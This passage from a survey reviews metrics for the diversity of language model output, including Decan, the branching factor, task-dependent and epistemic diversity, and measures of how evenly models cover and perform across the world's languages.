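Raising OLMo's temperature to about 1.9 closed the gap in the score, but only 93% of the resulting text fell within the region of the training text, by the precision measure of Le Bronnec and colleagues. Wu and Farnia's own method, which generates ten continuations per opening and gives the rarer ones more weight, reaches a precision of 98%. But its text is much more predictable to an independent language model than real text is, with an average surprise of 3.7 compared with 4.7. The high-temperature text is closer to real text, at 4.9. Wu and Farnia count lower surprise as better, which is the wrong standard if the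 aim is to match the training data.

The method requires the training data, which few developers release, so outsiders cannot apply it to models such as GPT, Claude or Gemini.

### Predictability to another model

A measure from Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, needs no human text or training data. It uses a base model to test how predictable each answer becomes once the other answers are in the context. If nine metaphors have compared time to a river, a tenth river is easy to predict. The score, called Decan, has four steps:

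1. Put the prompt and all the answers into the base model's context, one after another.
2. Compute the surprise of the last answer, which is −log₂ of its probability, and divide by its length in bytes. Average this over many random orders of the answers to get a.
3. Compute the surprise per byte of each answer with only the prompt in the context, and average to get h.
4. Multiply: Decan = 2^(−h) × a.

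The factor 2^(−h) keeps gibberish from scoring well. For example, fluent answers with h = 1 might score 0.40 if they differ (a = 0.8) and 0.05 if they repeat one another (a = 0.1). Random characters, with h and a both equal to 6, score only 0.09.

Decan also depends on how surprising each answer is on its own. When the answers have nothing in common, a equals h and the score is h × 2^(−h). This score is 0.43 for plain prose at 0.7 bits per byte and peaks at 0.53 at 1.44 bits per byte. Two sets of unrelated answers can therefore score differently because of their style.

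The score failed some of its designers' checks. They built coherent and scrambled sets of ten responses, each with only three underlying patterns. With GPT-2 as the base model, the coherent set scored higher (0.26 to 0.19), but with the stronger Qwen2.5-3B, the scrambled set did (0.29 to 0.19). Ten responses are enough for a good base model to pick up all three patterns, so the last coherent response is no longer surprising. Khoriaty and colleagues suggest reporting the whole curve of surprise as responses accumulate, which would show how quickly surprise falls.

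The researchers chose the formula based on how it performed on Tevet and Berant's test sets. On those sets, replacing the base model with one of 30 billion parameters did not close the gap with Sentence-BERT.

An experiment they ran after fixing the formula gives more independent support. They drew ten answers per prompt from each training stage of OLMo 2 7B. On 150 general prompts, the average score fell from 0.481 for the base model to 0.329 after SFT, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after reinforcement learning. The table's p-value of 1.0 for the fall between SFT and DPO is probably a misprint, because it conflicts with the text and with the size of the effect. Surprise per byte tends to fall as a text goes on, so the researchers cut answers to equal length, which forced them to drop 111 of their 300 prompts.

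Decan can score both human writing and the output of closed commercial models because it needs only the answers and a base model whose probabilities are available. But it can't detect differences that don't affect the base model's probabilities, and scores from different base models aren't comparable.

### The model's own probabilities

The branching factor uses the probabilities of the model under test. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, define it as the effective number of likely next tokens, averaged over an answer:

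branching factor = exp(H / N)

H is the entropy of the model's distribution over whole answers, and N is the number of tokens. The formula is based on a tree in which every step offers B equally likely choices, so there are B^N possible texts after N steps. It gives the B for which B^N equals exp(H), the model's effective number of texts.

If the word after "Time is a" is "river", "thief" or "weaver" with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the effective number of choices is 2.45. If the two tokens after that are certain, the branching factor over the three steps is the cube root of 2.45, or 1.35.

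Computing H exactly would require every possible answer, so Yang and colleagues sample 50 answers per prompt. For short answers, they calculate the entropy at each step from the probabilities of all possible tokens. For long answers, they use only the probabilities of the tokens the model chose, since the averages from the two methods converge as a text gets longer. They warn that averaging over sampled tokens underestimates entropy when there are few samples, because it misses rare words. But their method for long answers, as printed, also averages over sampled tokens, so it may have the same problem.

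The branching factor usually falls as an answer goes on, so a model that writes long answers will tend to have a lower average than one that writes short answers. A fair comparison has to measure models at the same positions in the text. Yang and colleagues do this, and report that the factor is two to five times lower in aligned models than in base models.

Differences between tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, also affect the result. If a tokenizer splits river, thief and weaver into two tokens each instead of one, and the first token determines the second, the factor for that choice falls from 2.45 to 1.57 even though the model writes the same words. Yang (2026), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, therefore advises against treating differences between model families as precise.

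The branching factor requires the model's probabilities at every step, which usually means having its weights. Like the word counts, it measures variety in wording rather than in ideas.

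## How diversity varies across tasks and domains

A task limits how much the text written for it can vary. A summary has to follow its article, while a story can be about almost anything, so even a model that wrote exactly as people do would score lower on diversity for summaries than for stories. A low raw diversity score could therefore come from either a repetitive model or a restrictive task.

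To separate the two, researchers build a comparison in four steps:

1. Choose several tasks for which people have already written text.
2. Fix the temperature, top-p and maximum length, and use the same settings for every model.
3. Score each task separately.
4. Compare each score with that of the human text for the same task.

Dividing a model's diversity score by the human score in the same domain can change which domain ranks as more diverse. Suppose a model scores 40 on encyclopedia articles and 45 on stories, while people score 40 and 60. The model's stories have the higher score but reach only 75% of the human level, while its articles match the human level.

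### Six models on five tasks

Guo and colleagues used this design for their benchmark of linguistic diversity. They tested Llama, Mistral, Falcon, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo models of about 7 billion parameters on five tasks. The tasks ranged from continuing Wikipedia text to writing stories, and each had 10,000 samples.

On stories, the models trail human writers in lexical, syntactic and semantic diversity, which is consistent with some of them reproducing only a small share of human sentence structures. In dialogue, the models score higher than the human references on two of these three measures. This results from a quirk of the dialogue data, not from chatbots conversing more inventively than people. Any such comparison has the same weakness, because the human score describes one dataset rather than people in general, and almost any model will outscore human lines that are unusually uniform.

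The pairwise correlations between the lexical, syntactic and semantic scores are 0.13, −0.14 and 0.55. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for, which is about 2% for the two weaker pairs and 30% for the strongest. The three scores therefore don't seem to reflect one underlying quality, as they would need to for a combined number to make sense. If they were combined, the ranking of models would depend on how much weight the evaluator gave to each score, and there is no obvious right weighting.

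News shows a similar shortfall in wording and grammar. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) uses a detailed formal grammar of English to measure how varied the constructions and word types in news text are. Human news writing stays stable over time on every measure. Text from newer models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, is much less diverse than text from models trained before 2023, especially in vocabulary. However, the older models are base models and the newer ones are instruction-tuned, so post-training could account for the difference.

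### Which differences matter

*Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2025) shows that less variety can be good or bad. Compared with the available training data, models narrowed book reviews to positive ones, even for books with a mixed reception, which deprives readers of critical opinions. Models also produced efficient code more often, and most programmers are unlikely to mind that loss of variety.

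An evaluator therefore has to decide what kind of difference counts for each task. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) propose eight types of task in their task-dependence paper, earlier titled *LLM Output Homogenization is Task Dependent*. The last column gives the number of prompts of each type in their main experiment.

| Type of task | Example | Difference that counts | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
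| One correct answer | Name the largest Spanish-speaking country | None | 53 |
| Several correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country | Another correct answer | 16 |
| Random choice | Roll a six-sided die | Another outcome | 14 |
| Problem with one solution | Count the divisors of 196 | Another method | 55 |
| Problem with many solutions | Design a comfortable room that uses little energy | Another solution | 50 |
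| Factual inquiry | Explain why Isaac Newton is famous | Another factual perspective | 23 |
| Creative writing | Tell a riddle | Another plot, tone, genre or structure | 45 |
| Advice or opinion | Suggest a Mother's Day gift | Another viewpoint | 88 |

In the researchers' user study of 22 annotators, language models that applied these definitions matched human judgments better than cosine distance did. Some annotators judged pairs of answers by a general definition of difference, and others by the definition for the task. But the researchers chose short answers to save annotators' time. They also discarded the judgments on mathematical problems, because several annotators said they didn't know enough mathematics to follow the solutions. The study therefore provides no evidence for the definition used for those problems.

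In the main experiment, Jain and colleagues gave the 344 prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and collected five answers per prompt under each sampling method. They compared ordinary sampling at three temperatures, general requests for different answers, and requests that specified the kind of difference the task called for.

Specific requests for diversity made the clearest difference on mathematics. A general request for different answers didn't produce different methods, but a request for another problem-solving strategy gave two or three methods among the five answers. On open-ended tasks, specific requests also beat general ones for all five models. They made no significant difference on random choices or questions with several correct answers, probably because a general request already made clear what would count as a different answer.

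With high temperatures and general requests, models gave about two different answers to questions with one correct answer, but this probably overstates how much they vary on facts they know. Almost all these questions come from SimpleQA, a set designed to be hard for leading models; GPT-4o gets fewer than 40% right. A model that doesn't know the answer may guess differently each time. When the request stated that there was only one correct answer, the three commercial models gave the same answer every time, though not necessarily the right one.

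The other task types also overlap with particular datasets. All 50 prompts for problems with many solutions come from one collection of puzzles about improvising with household objects, such as tightening a doorknob without a screwdriver. Results for that type may not apply to designing a building or writing a business plan.

Jain and colleagues also defined difference for the judge in almost the same words they used in the request to the model. The request for creative writing told the model to vary elements such as tone, genre and structure, and the judge counted two stories as different if those elements differed. The result shows that models can follow the instruction, but it is weaker evidence that readers would find the stories more varied. The method also relies on the model recognising the type of task. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini classified 82% to 86% of the prompts correctly, compared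 with 56% for Llama and 46% for Mistral.

Whether more diverse answers seem worse also depends on the metrics. When diversity was measured by vocabulary and quality by a general reward model, GPT-4o's more diverse answers were clearly worse. The loss in quality was negligible when diversity was measured by the task's own definition of difference and quality by a checklist written for each prompt. This suggests that some reported trade-offs between diversity and quality come from the metrics, although the checklist grades run only from 1 to 5 and could miss small losses.

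### Which open-ended questions people ask

Jain and colleagues chose their prompts to represent every type of task, so the numbers in the table don't show how often people ask each kind of question. Jiang and colleagues' dataset, Infinity-Chat, is better evidence on this. They started with 37,426 English questions of 15 to 200 characters that people had asked GPT-4, and used GPT-4o to select the 26,070 that allow many good answers. They worked out categories by hand from about 100 questions, then had GPT-4o label the rest.

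The scheme has six categories and 17 subcategories, counting the two undivided categories as one subcategory each.

| Category | Share of open-ended questions |
|---|---|
| Creative content | 58.0% |
| Brainstorming and ideas | 15.2% |
| Open-ended inquiry | Analysis and interpretation 22.6%, hypothetical scenarios 22.2%, abstract concepts 10.0%, philosophy 3.5%, ambiguous everyday questions 2.6% |
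| Alternative perspectives | Controversial questions 2.5%, value-laden questions 2.3% |
| Alternative styles | Writing genres 38.5%, communication styles 3.2% |
| Information-seeking | Concept explanations 23.6%, skill development 23.5%, problem solving 19.3%, recommendations 11.0%, personal advice 4.1%, decision support 2.2% |

GPT-4o could give a question more than one label, so the shares add up to 264%, or about 2.6 labels per question. For example, a request for a play script in the style of a comic strip is for both creative content and a writing genre. This overlap makes it hard to use the shares as weights for an overall diversity score, since the same question would count several times.

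Among short, open-ended questions in English, creative requests are far more common than questions about values or controversies, which together make up less than 5%. These shares leave out other requests, such as editing a long document.

Jiang and colleagues checked that the questions were open-ended by having three people rate each of 100 questions. For 89 questions, at least two of the three raters agreed that the question was open-ended. In about 35% of the individual ratings, the rater estimated that the question had more than 20 reasonable answers, and in 19%, fewer than three.

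Models vary their answers only slightly more when a question is more open-ended. Across 42 models, the average similarity between answers was 0.800 for highly open-ended questions and 0.837 for the others. But Jiang and colleagues called a question highly open-ended if any one of its three raters thought it had more than 20 reasonable answers. If raters had picked that option at random 35% of the time, 72% of questions would have qualified. Because the split is so rough, the true difference could be larger.

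### How varied the facts are

Facts might seem to leave no room for diversity, but a person who asks about the French Revolution could learn about bread prices, the royal finances or the Terror. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, define epistemic diversity as the diversity of claims about the world in a set of outputs. They measured it for 27 models released between late 2022 and August 2025:

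1. They chose 155 topics, of which 30 were general, such as democracy and plastic waste, and 125 were people and events from 12 countries.
2. They put each topic into the same 200 prompt templates, such as a request for an essay, and collected 1.7 million answers.
3. Llama 3.1 70B split the answers into 70 million separate claims.
4. An NLI classifier grouped claims that meant the same thing. A claim joined a group only if it and a claim already in the group each entailed the other.
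5. They calculated the effective number of claims for each model and topic, using the same exponential of entropy that ecologists use for species.

The classifier can separate contradictory claims that have similar embeddings. For example, "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and the same sentence with "not" added have a cosine similarity of 0.94. An automatic judge rated the coherence of the classifier's groups 4.17 out of 5, compared with 3.48 for groups made with embeddings alone. However, the classifier was too strict, since about 14% of the ungrouped claims that the judge checked belonged in a group. The count of different claims is therefore too high.

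Asking every model the same number of questions doesn't make the samples comparable. A repetitive model may reveal nearly all its claims in 200 answers, while a more varied one still has many left. Wright and colleagues therefore estimate how complete each sample is:

completeness = 1 − (f₁/n) × (n − 1)f₁ / ((n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂)

Here n is the number of claims, f₁ is the number of meanings that occur once and f₂ is the number that occur twice. If a sample of 100 claims has 20 meanings that occur once and 10 that occur twice, its completeness is 0.80, so roughly one in five further claims from the same model would have a new meaning. Before comparing models on a topic, the researchers reduced every sample to the completeness of the least complete one.

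Diversity rose over time in every model family except Qwen. GPT-5 scored highest, with an effective number of 2,621 claims per topic, more than five times that of GPT-4o. It was also the newest model in the study, so the results don't show whether the rise continued after August 2025. Most of the trend disappeared when Wright and colleagues instead measured the cosine similarity between whole answers. They think this is because embeddings are too coarse. That is plausible for facts, because two essays on the same topic can be similar in overall meaning but contain different details.

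The top 40 Google results for each topic were still more varied than any model's output, with an effective number of 3,110 claims, 18.7% more than GPT-5. The true gap is probably wider, because the researchers couldn't make the web sample as complete as the others. But the 40 pages have dozens of authors, so this compares one model with many people. That's the right comparison for someone worried that chatbots will replace search, but it doesn't show that a model knows less than a typical author.

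Retrieval-augmented generation, which gives a model relevant web text along with the prompt, raised the effective number by about 657 from an average of 940, a gain of 70%. This benefit depends on the web pages being varied, and Wright and colleagues warn that it could shrink if more of them contain text written by models.

Larger models scored lower. Medium-sized models averaged about 910, while those with up to 8 billion parameters scored 219 higher and those with 27 billion or more scored 186 lower. Wright and colleagues suggest that larger models memorise more and so give more uniform answers.

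Another explanation is that small models make more mistakes. The score doesn't depend on whether claims are true, so a model that invents a different birthplace for Nelson Mandela each time gets a higher score. Precise detail raises the score too. "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989" and "the Berlin Wall fell on 9 November 1989" count as different claims, because the first doesn't entail the second. A rise in the score could therefore mean more knowledge, more detail or more errors, and the study can't separate them.

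Retrieval increased diversity more for some countries' topics than for others. Without it, topics from most countries scored about the same, but those from Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and Brazil scored higher. Retrieval increased diversity most for general topics and for topics from the United States, India, Russia, France and China. The gain was larger where the retrieved web pages were more varied, with a correlation of 0.73 across the 12 countries and the general topics. The researchers ran their searches from the United States, which may explain part of this pattern.

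They also matched the models' claims to Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language for eight countries. For five countries, the models' answers reflected significantly more of the variety in the English articles than in the local ones. The other three showed no significant difference. All the prompts were in English, so the result doesn't show what a user who asks in Korean or Portuguese would receive.

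*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) found that different companies' models had given increasingly similar answers over three years to two sets of creative prompts, including one from Infinity-Chat. Wright and colleagues found a trend toward more varied facts, but they measured diversity within each model rather than between models, so both trends can be true at once.

### Whether a model is equally good at everything

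Diversity can also mean the range of domains a model covers, and this coverage can be uneven. An employer who wants one model for contracts, code and customer emails needs it to be competent at all three, but an average score can hide a weakness in one. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes this unevenness as pockets of high competence and holes of high error, and analyses its economic effects. No established metric measures how evenly a model's abilities are spread across domains.

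The nearest candidate is the Anisotropy Index in *ReLE* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese language models with 22 areas of ability:

index = 1 − average correlation between every two areas

The correlations are calculated across models, so a high score means that a model's rank in one area poorly predicts its rank in another. The score was 0.74, which corresponds to an average correlation of 0.26.

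The index describes a group of models, not how evenly each model performs across areas. Suppose three models score 90, 80 and 70 on code and 30, 20 and 10 on law. The correlation between the two areas is 1, so the index is 0, although every model is far better at code than at law. If three other models score 71, 70 and 72 on code and 70, 72 and 71 on law, the correlation is −0.5 and the index is 1.5, although each model is almost equally good at both.

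*From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) scores individual models with a Profile Stability Index, which compares a model's scores in ten domains before and after a change in the test conditions. The index is high if the model's strengths and weaknesses stay in the same domains. It doesn't measure how even the scores are, so a model that is always excellent at reasoning and always terrible at memory gets a high score.

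The gap between a model's best and worst domains is hard to interpret because 75% on a mathematics test and 75% on a translation test may not represent the same level of ability. One test may be much harder. Dividing each score by a human score would help only if comparable people had taken every test. The choice of domains also matters, since splitting mathematics into algebra, geometry and statistics would triple its weight in any average and could make the same model look more even or less even.

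## Measuring which languages are covered

People usually describe the language coverage of a model or test by counting languages. The count measures variety but not disparity, so twenty related European languages count for as much as twenty from different families. Researchers often call their language samples "typologically diverse", meaning varied in grammatical structure. In *What is "Typological Diversity" in NLP?*, Ploeger, Poelman and colleagues (2024) measured the diversity of samples described this way and found that it varied considerably. They also showed that a skewed sample can make a model's multilingual performance look better than it is.

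### How much data each language has

Models learn from text, and most languages have very little of it in digital form. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) sorted 2,485 languages into six classes by counting two things for each language. The first was the number of labelled data sets, which people have annotated for a particular task, in two large catalogues. The second was the number of Wikipedia pages, a rough measure of raw text.

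| Class | Data available | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Virtually no raw text | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Warlpiri, Bora |
| 1 | Some raw text, almost no labelled data | 222 | 1.0 billion | Navajo, Bhojpuri |
| 2 | A few labelled data sets | 19 | 0.3 billion | Zulu, Irish |
| 3 | Plenty of raw text, too little labelled data | 28 | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Hebrew |
| 4 | Much raw text, less labelled data than class 5 | 18 | 1.6 billion | Russian, Korean |
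| 5 | Large amounts of both | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Spanish |

A model that handles all 25 languages in classes 4 and 5 reaches 4.1 billion speakers but covers only 1% of the languages. It also misses many grammatical features found in other languages. Joshi and colleagues looked up each language in the World Atlas of Language Structures, a database of grammatical features such as word order. Of the database's 1,139 feature values, 549 occur in languages from classes 0 to 2 but in none from classes 3 to 5.

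The classes predict performance fairly well. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) found that all three models it tested were more accurate on languages in higher classes. But the classes are crude, because they count every labelled data set equally, whatever its size, and the counts date from 2020.

### Which grammars a sample contains

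Ponti, Glavaš and colleagues (2020), in *XCOPA*, proposed a typology index that measures the grammatical variety of a sample directly:

1. Describe each language by 103 yes-or-no features, such as whether the object comes before the verb.
2. For each feature, find the share p of the sample's languages that have it.
3. Compute the entropy of that feature, H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).
4. Average H over all 103 features.

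If one language in a sample of twenty European languages puts the object first, the entropy for that feature is 0.29. If ten of the twenty languages in a more varied sample do so, the entropy is 1, the maximum. If all the languages have the same grammar, every feature has an entropy of 0, so the index is also 0. Many grammatical features tend to occur together, so the index can count one underlying difference several times.

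Ponti and colleagues added two simpler scores. The family index is the number of language families in a sample divided by the number of languages. It is 1 for their own test, XCOPA, whose 11 languages come from 11 families. The geography index is the entropy of the sample's distribution over six world regions.

Scores from different papers may not be comparable, because entropy depends on the base of the logarithm. Ponti and colleagues give XCOPA a typology index of 0.41, but *A Measure for Transparent Comparison of Linguistic Diversity* (Samardžić, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) gives it 0.586. Multiplying 0.586 by the natural logarithm of 2 yields 0.41, so the earlier paper probably used natural logarithms. In that case, its maximum is 0.69, although the paper lists it as 1.

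The geography index seems to have the opposite mistake. XCOPA has seven languages from Eurasia and one from each of four other regions. This distribution gives the printed score of 1.67 only with base-2 logarithms, for which the maximum is 2.58, not the printed 1.79. XCOPA is therefore further from an even spread across regions than it appears.

### Comparing a sample with a reference

The typology index is highest when half the languages in a sample have each feature, even if the feature is rare in the world. Ponti and colleagues wanted this, because unusual languages are a harder test of a model. Samardžić and colleagues instead compare a sample with a reference collection called TeDDi, which has 89 languages from 51 families. The method works with any numerical feature, such as mean word length:

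1. Measure the average word length in each language.
2. Sort the languages into bins, such as 3 to 4 characters or 4 to 5, and count the languages in each bin. Do the same for the reference.
3. If one set has fewer languages, multiply its counts so that both totals match.
4. For each bin, take the smaller of the two counts and the larger of the two. Add up the smaller ones and divide by the sum of the larger ones.

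The result is the min-max Jaccard score. It runs from 0 to 1, and 1 means that the sample has the same distribution as the reference. Here is an example with ten languages in each set:

| Mean word length | Sample | Reference | Smaller | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Medium | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Long | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 6 | 14 |

The score is 6/14, or 0.43. The bins also show that it is low because the sample has too many languages with short words and none with long ones.

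Because the score compares proportions, removing languages from a sample can raise it. In the example, adding two languages with long words raises the score to 0.58, but so does dropping four of the languages with short words. Samardžić and colleagues suggest removing languages with short words from one sample that has too many of them. This makes sense for designing a balanced test, but it would be a poor guide for a developer deciding which languages a model should support, because dropping a language doesn't help its speakers.

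Word length is used as a proxy for morphology, the way a language builds words out of smaller parts, because languages that pack a lot of grammar into each word tend to have long words. Across 29 languages, mean word length had a correlation of 0.69 with a score for morphological complexity based on the World Atlas of Language Structures. Turkish is an exception, with the highest complexity of the 29 but only moderately long words. Mean word length can be estimated from 500 words of text, whereas grammatical databases have many gaps. The software that Samardžić and colleagues used fills these gaps by copying values from the closest language, and about 40% of its values are copies.

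The table shows scores for some well-known data sets. The first Jaccard column uses the 103 grammatical features, and the second uses word length.

| Data set | Languages | Families | Jaccard, grammar | Jaccard, word length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Dependencies | 106 | 20 | 0.736 | 0.650 |
| Bible 100 | 103 | 30 | 0.811 | 0.534 |
| Multilingual BERT's training languages | 97 | 15 | 0.710 | 0.603 |
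| XTREME | 40 | 14 | 0.775 | 0.457 |
| XGLUE | 19 | 7 | 0.674 | 0.504 |
| XCOPA | 11 | 11 | 0.737 | 0.608 |

XCOPA's 11 languages score at least as high as the 97 languages that Google used to train multilingual BERT, an early language model. The scores are close, especially for word length, so having 86 more languages made almost no difference. Nearly all the data sets lack languages with very long words. TeDDi has only 12 languages whose words average more than seven characters, and all of them except Luvale and Zulu are extinct, endangered or vulnerable.

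The languages chosen for a test also affect its results. *A Principled Framework for Evaluating on Typologically Diverse Languages* (Ploeger, Høeg-Petersen and Schlichtkrull, 2024) presents a method for picking a varied sample from any list of languages. It also gives evidence that the sample affects how well conclusions about a model generalise to other languages.

### Averaging performance over speakers or languages

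A varied list of languages doesn't show how well a model works in each. Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, combine performance in all languages into one number, the global utility:

utility of a language, u = score in that language / best possible score

weight of a language, d = n^τ / sum of n^τ over all languages

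global utility = sum over all languages of d × u

Here n is the number of speakers. Languages count in proportion to their speakers when τ is 1 and equally when τ is 0. Suppose three languages have 90 million, 9 million and 1 million speakers, and a model's utility in them is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. The global utility is 0.87 when τ is 1, 0.77 when τ is 0.5 and 0.53 when τ is 0.

The choice of τ also determines which language a developer should improve first. Weighting languages by their number of speakers favours Mandarin and Hindi. Intermediate values favour languages such as Amharic and Yoruba, which have many speakers but poor language technology, and values near 0 favour small languages such as North Sami.

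*GlobalBench* (2023) counts a model's performance as zero in any language without a test. If a model scores 0.9 on a task with tests in only 15 of the world's 6,500 languages, its equally weighted utility is 0.002, so the figure mostly reflects how many languages have tests.

### Measuring the gap between languages

An average can rise because a model improves in languages that it already handles well. Khanuja, Ruder and Talukdar (2022), in *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology*, therefore also report the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. For n languages with scores s, it is

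G = sum over all i and j of |sᵢ − sⱼ| / (2 × n² × mean score)

A Gini coefficient of 0 means equal performance in every language, and a value near 1 means that the model works in only one. *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) points out two weaknesses. Gini measures gaps only relative to the average, so a large absolute gap can produce a small coefficient. It also doesn't reflect the level of performance, so a model that is equally bad in every language gets a perfect score. Sen welfare (after the economist Amartya Sen) addresses the second weakness by multiplying mean performance by one minus the Gini coefficient.

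The table applies these metrics to four invented models, each tested in three languages.

| Model | Scores | Mean | Best minus worst | Gini | Sen welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.45, 0.30, 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| C | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.925, 0.70, 0.325 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.52 |

Model A scores twice as high as model B in every language, but the two have the same Gini coefficient. Model C has a higher Sen welfare than B despite scoring lower in two of the three languages, because the metric gives a lot of weight to equality. Model D has the same knowledge as A, but it takes a four-option multiple-choice test and guesses when it can't answer. Guessing raises its score most in its weakest language, so D's scores look more equal than A's. Gini coefficients from multiple-choice tests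 and open questions are therefore not comparable.

Comparisons between languages can also be distorted because some languages have only easy tests. *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) estimates each language's potential using a statistical model that separates the difficulty of the language from the difficulty of the test. Italian has the highest average raw score (83.2), probably because its tests are easier, but it ranks fifth for potential (75.7), behind Dutch, Polish, English and Portuguese.

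### How evenly current models perform

*Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday common sense, has some of the best recent figures. More than 350 researchers from over 65 countries built it, and it now covers 141 language varieties. One part has 103 four-choice questions translated into 131 varieties. Native speakers checked every translation. The table shows how three leading commercial models from 2026 scored on this part.

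| Model | Best language | Worst language |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 20% |

Guessing would get 25% of the answers right. With 103 questions, the margin of error around that figure is about eight percentage points, so none of the three models did clearly better than chance in its worst language.

These gaps make the models look more uneven than they are, because each depends on a single extreme language. For 125 of the 131 varieties, at least one model scored 90% or more. Only four varieties, all from Nigeria, had no model above 80%: Ekpeye (33%), Idoma (37%), Isoko (60%) and Urhobo (66%). Counting the languages on which a model scores below a fixed standard is more informative than measuring the gap.

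Smaller models with public weights have more widespread problems. The best one tested, Google's Gemma 4 31B, averaged 88.1% on European languages and 60.5% on sub-Saharan African languages.

The other part of *Global PIQA* has questions that native speakers wrote about local life, such as food and customs. The best score for Lingala falls from 92% on the translated questions to 72% on the local ones, and the best score for Plateau Malagasy falls from 95% to 76%. The models can apparently read these languages but know less about the cultures. Each local question has only two possible answers, so guessing alone would get half of them right, and the real drop in knowledge may be larger than the drop in scores. However, the local questions also vary in difficulty between languages.

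Uppadhyay and colleagues tested seven open-weight models on 15 benchmarks in up to 63 languages. The average score rose steadily with Joshi's classes, from 0.42 for class 1 to 0.70 for class 5. The models scored low on largely the same languages.

To find out why, Uppadhyay and colleagues built a statistical model that separates the effects of the language, the test and the LLM. After allowing for the test and the LLM, scores in a typical language were eight or nine percentage points above or below average. Resource class, script, language family and distance from English together explained 79% of the variation between languages on knowledge tests and 92% on reasoning tests. These shares may be somewhat too high, because when a language is the only one in the sample with its family or script, that category automatically accounts for its score.

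The best single predictor of performance was how closely a model's internal representation of a language resembled its representation of English. Each standard deviation increase in this similarity was associated with scores 6.5 points higher on knowledge and 9.4 points higher on reasoning. This is a correlation, and Uppadhyay and colleagues did not test whether making the representations more alike would improve performance.

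*The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* (Pomerenke, Nothnagel and Ostermann, 2025) introduced a continuously updated monitor of the same name, which covers up to 200 languages and six kinds of task, including translation, mathematics and factual questions. The monitor rescales the scores for each task so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, then averages the results. A model's rescaled score can therefore change when a new model raises the maximum, even if its own answers stay the same.

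In July 2025, Google's models had the highest scores on the monitor. Swahili scored low for a language with so many speakers, while French, Spanish, Portuguese and German did well. Each model answered only ten questions per task and language. A model that got seven right would have a margin of error of about 28 percentage points, so a score on one task in one language is too imprecise to be of much use. Averages over many languages are more reliable. Many of the questions are also machine translations, so a low score may partly reflect a bad translation. Like the other metrics here, the monitor measures the quality of answers, not their variety, which researchers have studied separately in 13 languages.

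### Which languages the tests cover

Measuring a model's performance in a language requires a sound test in that language. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) audits 51 multilingual benchmarks, which together contain 242 data sets in 219 languages. A language model extracted the details of each benchmark from its paper, and people checked them.

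The depth of testing is uneven, although the list of languages looks balanced, with 65% in classes 0 and 1. The ten best-resourced languages have tests in a median of 14 of the 15 types of task, while the 160 languages in classes 0 to 2 typically have tests in only one to three. For class 0, more than half of the entries are translation or simple classification, such as deciding whether a text is positive or negative. Coding, safety and following instructions each make up about 1%. The audit includes only two of Oceania's more than 1,400 living languages.

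The audit's figures for the least-tested languages conflict. The main text says that 48 of the 219 languages (37%) appear in only one data set, but 48 is 22% of 219. The abstract and discussion give 36%, which would be about 79 languages. My guess is that the count may be left over from an earlier version with fewer languages, since 48 is 37% of about 130. Until there is a correction, the safe conclusion is that between a fifth and somewhat over a third of the languages appear in only one data set.

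Much of the material also comes from English. If each language in each data set counts as one instance, 56% of instances are translations from English, 36% are original and 8% are partly adapted. Only 35% of the data sets are translations, but these tend to cover more languages. The data sets with the most languages are therefore the least likely to reflect local life, while those written by native speakers cover few languages.

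A model that saw the English version of a test in training can also get inflated scores on its translations. To look for such leaks, the audit compared seven models' performance on original test questions and on nine paraphrases of each. It flagged 68% of model-language pairs on PAWS-X, a test from 2019, and 46% on MGSM, a mathematics test from 2022. On three tests from late 2024, it flagged 2% or fewer, which is no more than chance would produce at its 5% threshold.

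The method may miss leaks in languages with little data. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and if it writes poor ones in such a language, the comparison becomes less reliable.

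## How varied model output is in different languages

A model can be competent in a language and still give nearly the same answer every time. This is hard to test outside English because most diversity metrics rely on features or tools that other languages lack. The safest approach is to compare the model's text with text people wrote in the same language, since most distortions then affect both.

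### Why English metrics don't transfer

Metrics that count words are harder to apply to Chinese and Japanese, which don't put spaces between words. The three earlier answers, "time is a river", "time is a thief" and "time is a river", have a distinct-1 of 0.42 in English. In Chinese, the score depends on how the text is split. The first answer is 时间是河流, which has three words (时间 "time", 是 "is", 河流 "river") and five characters. A program that splits text at spaces treats each answer as one word, so distinct-1 is 2/3, or 0.67. Counting actual words gives 4/9, or 0.44, and counting characters gives 7/15, or 0.47.

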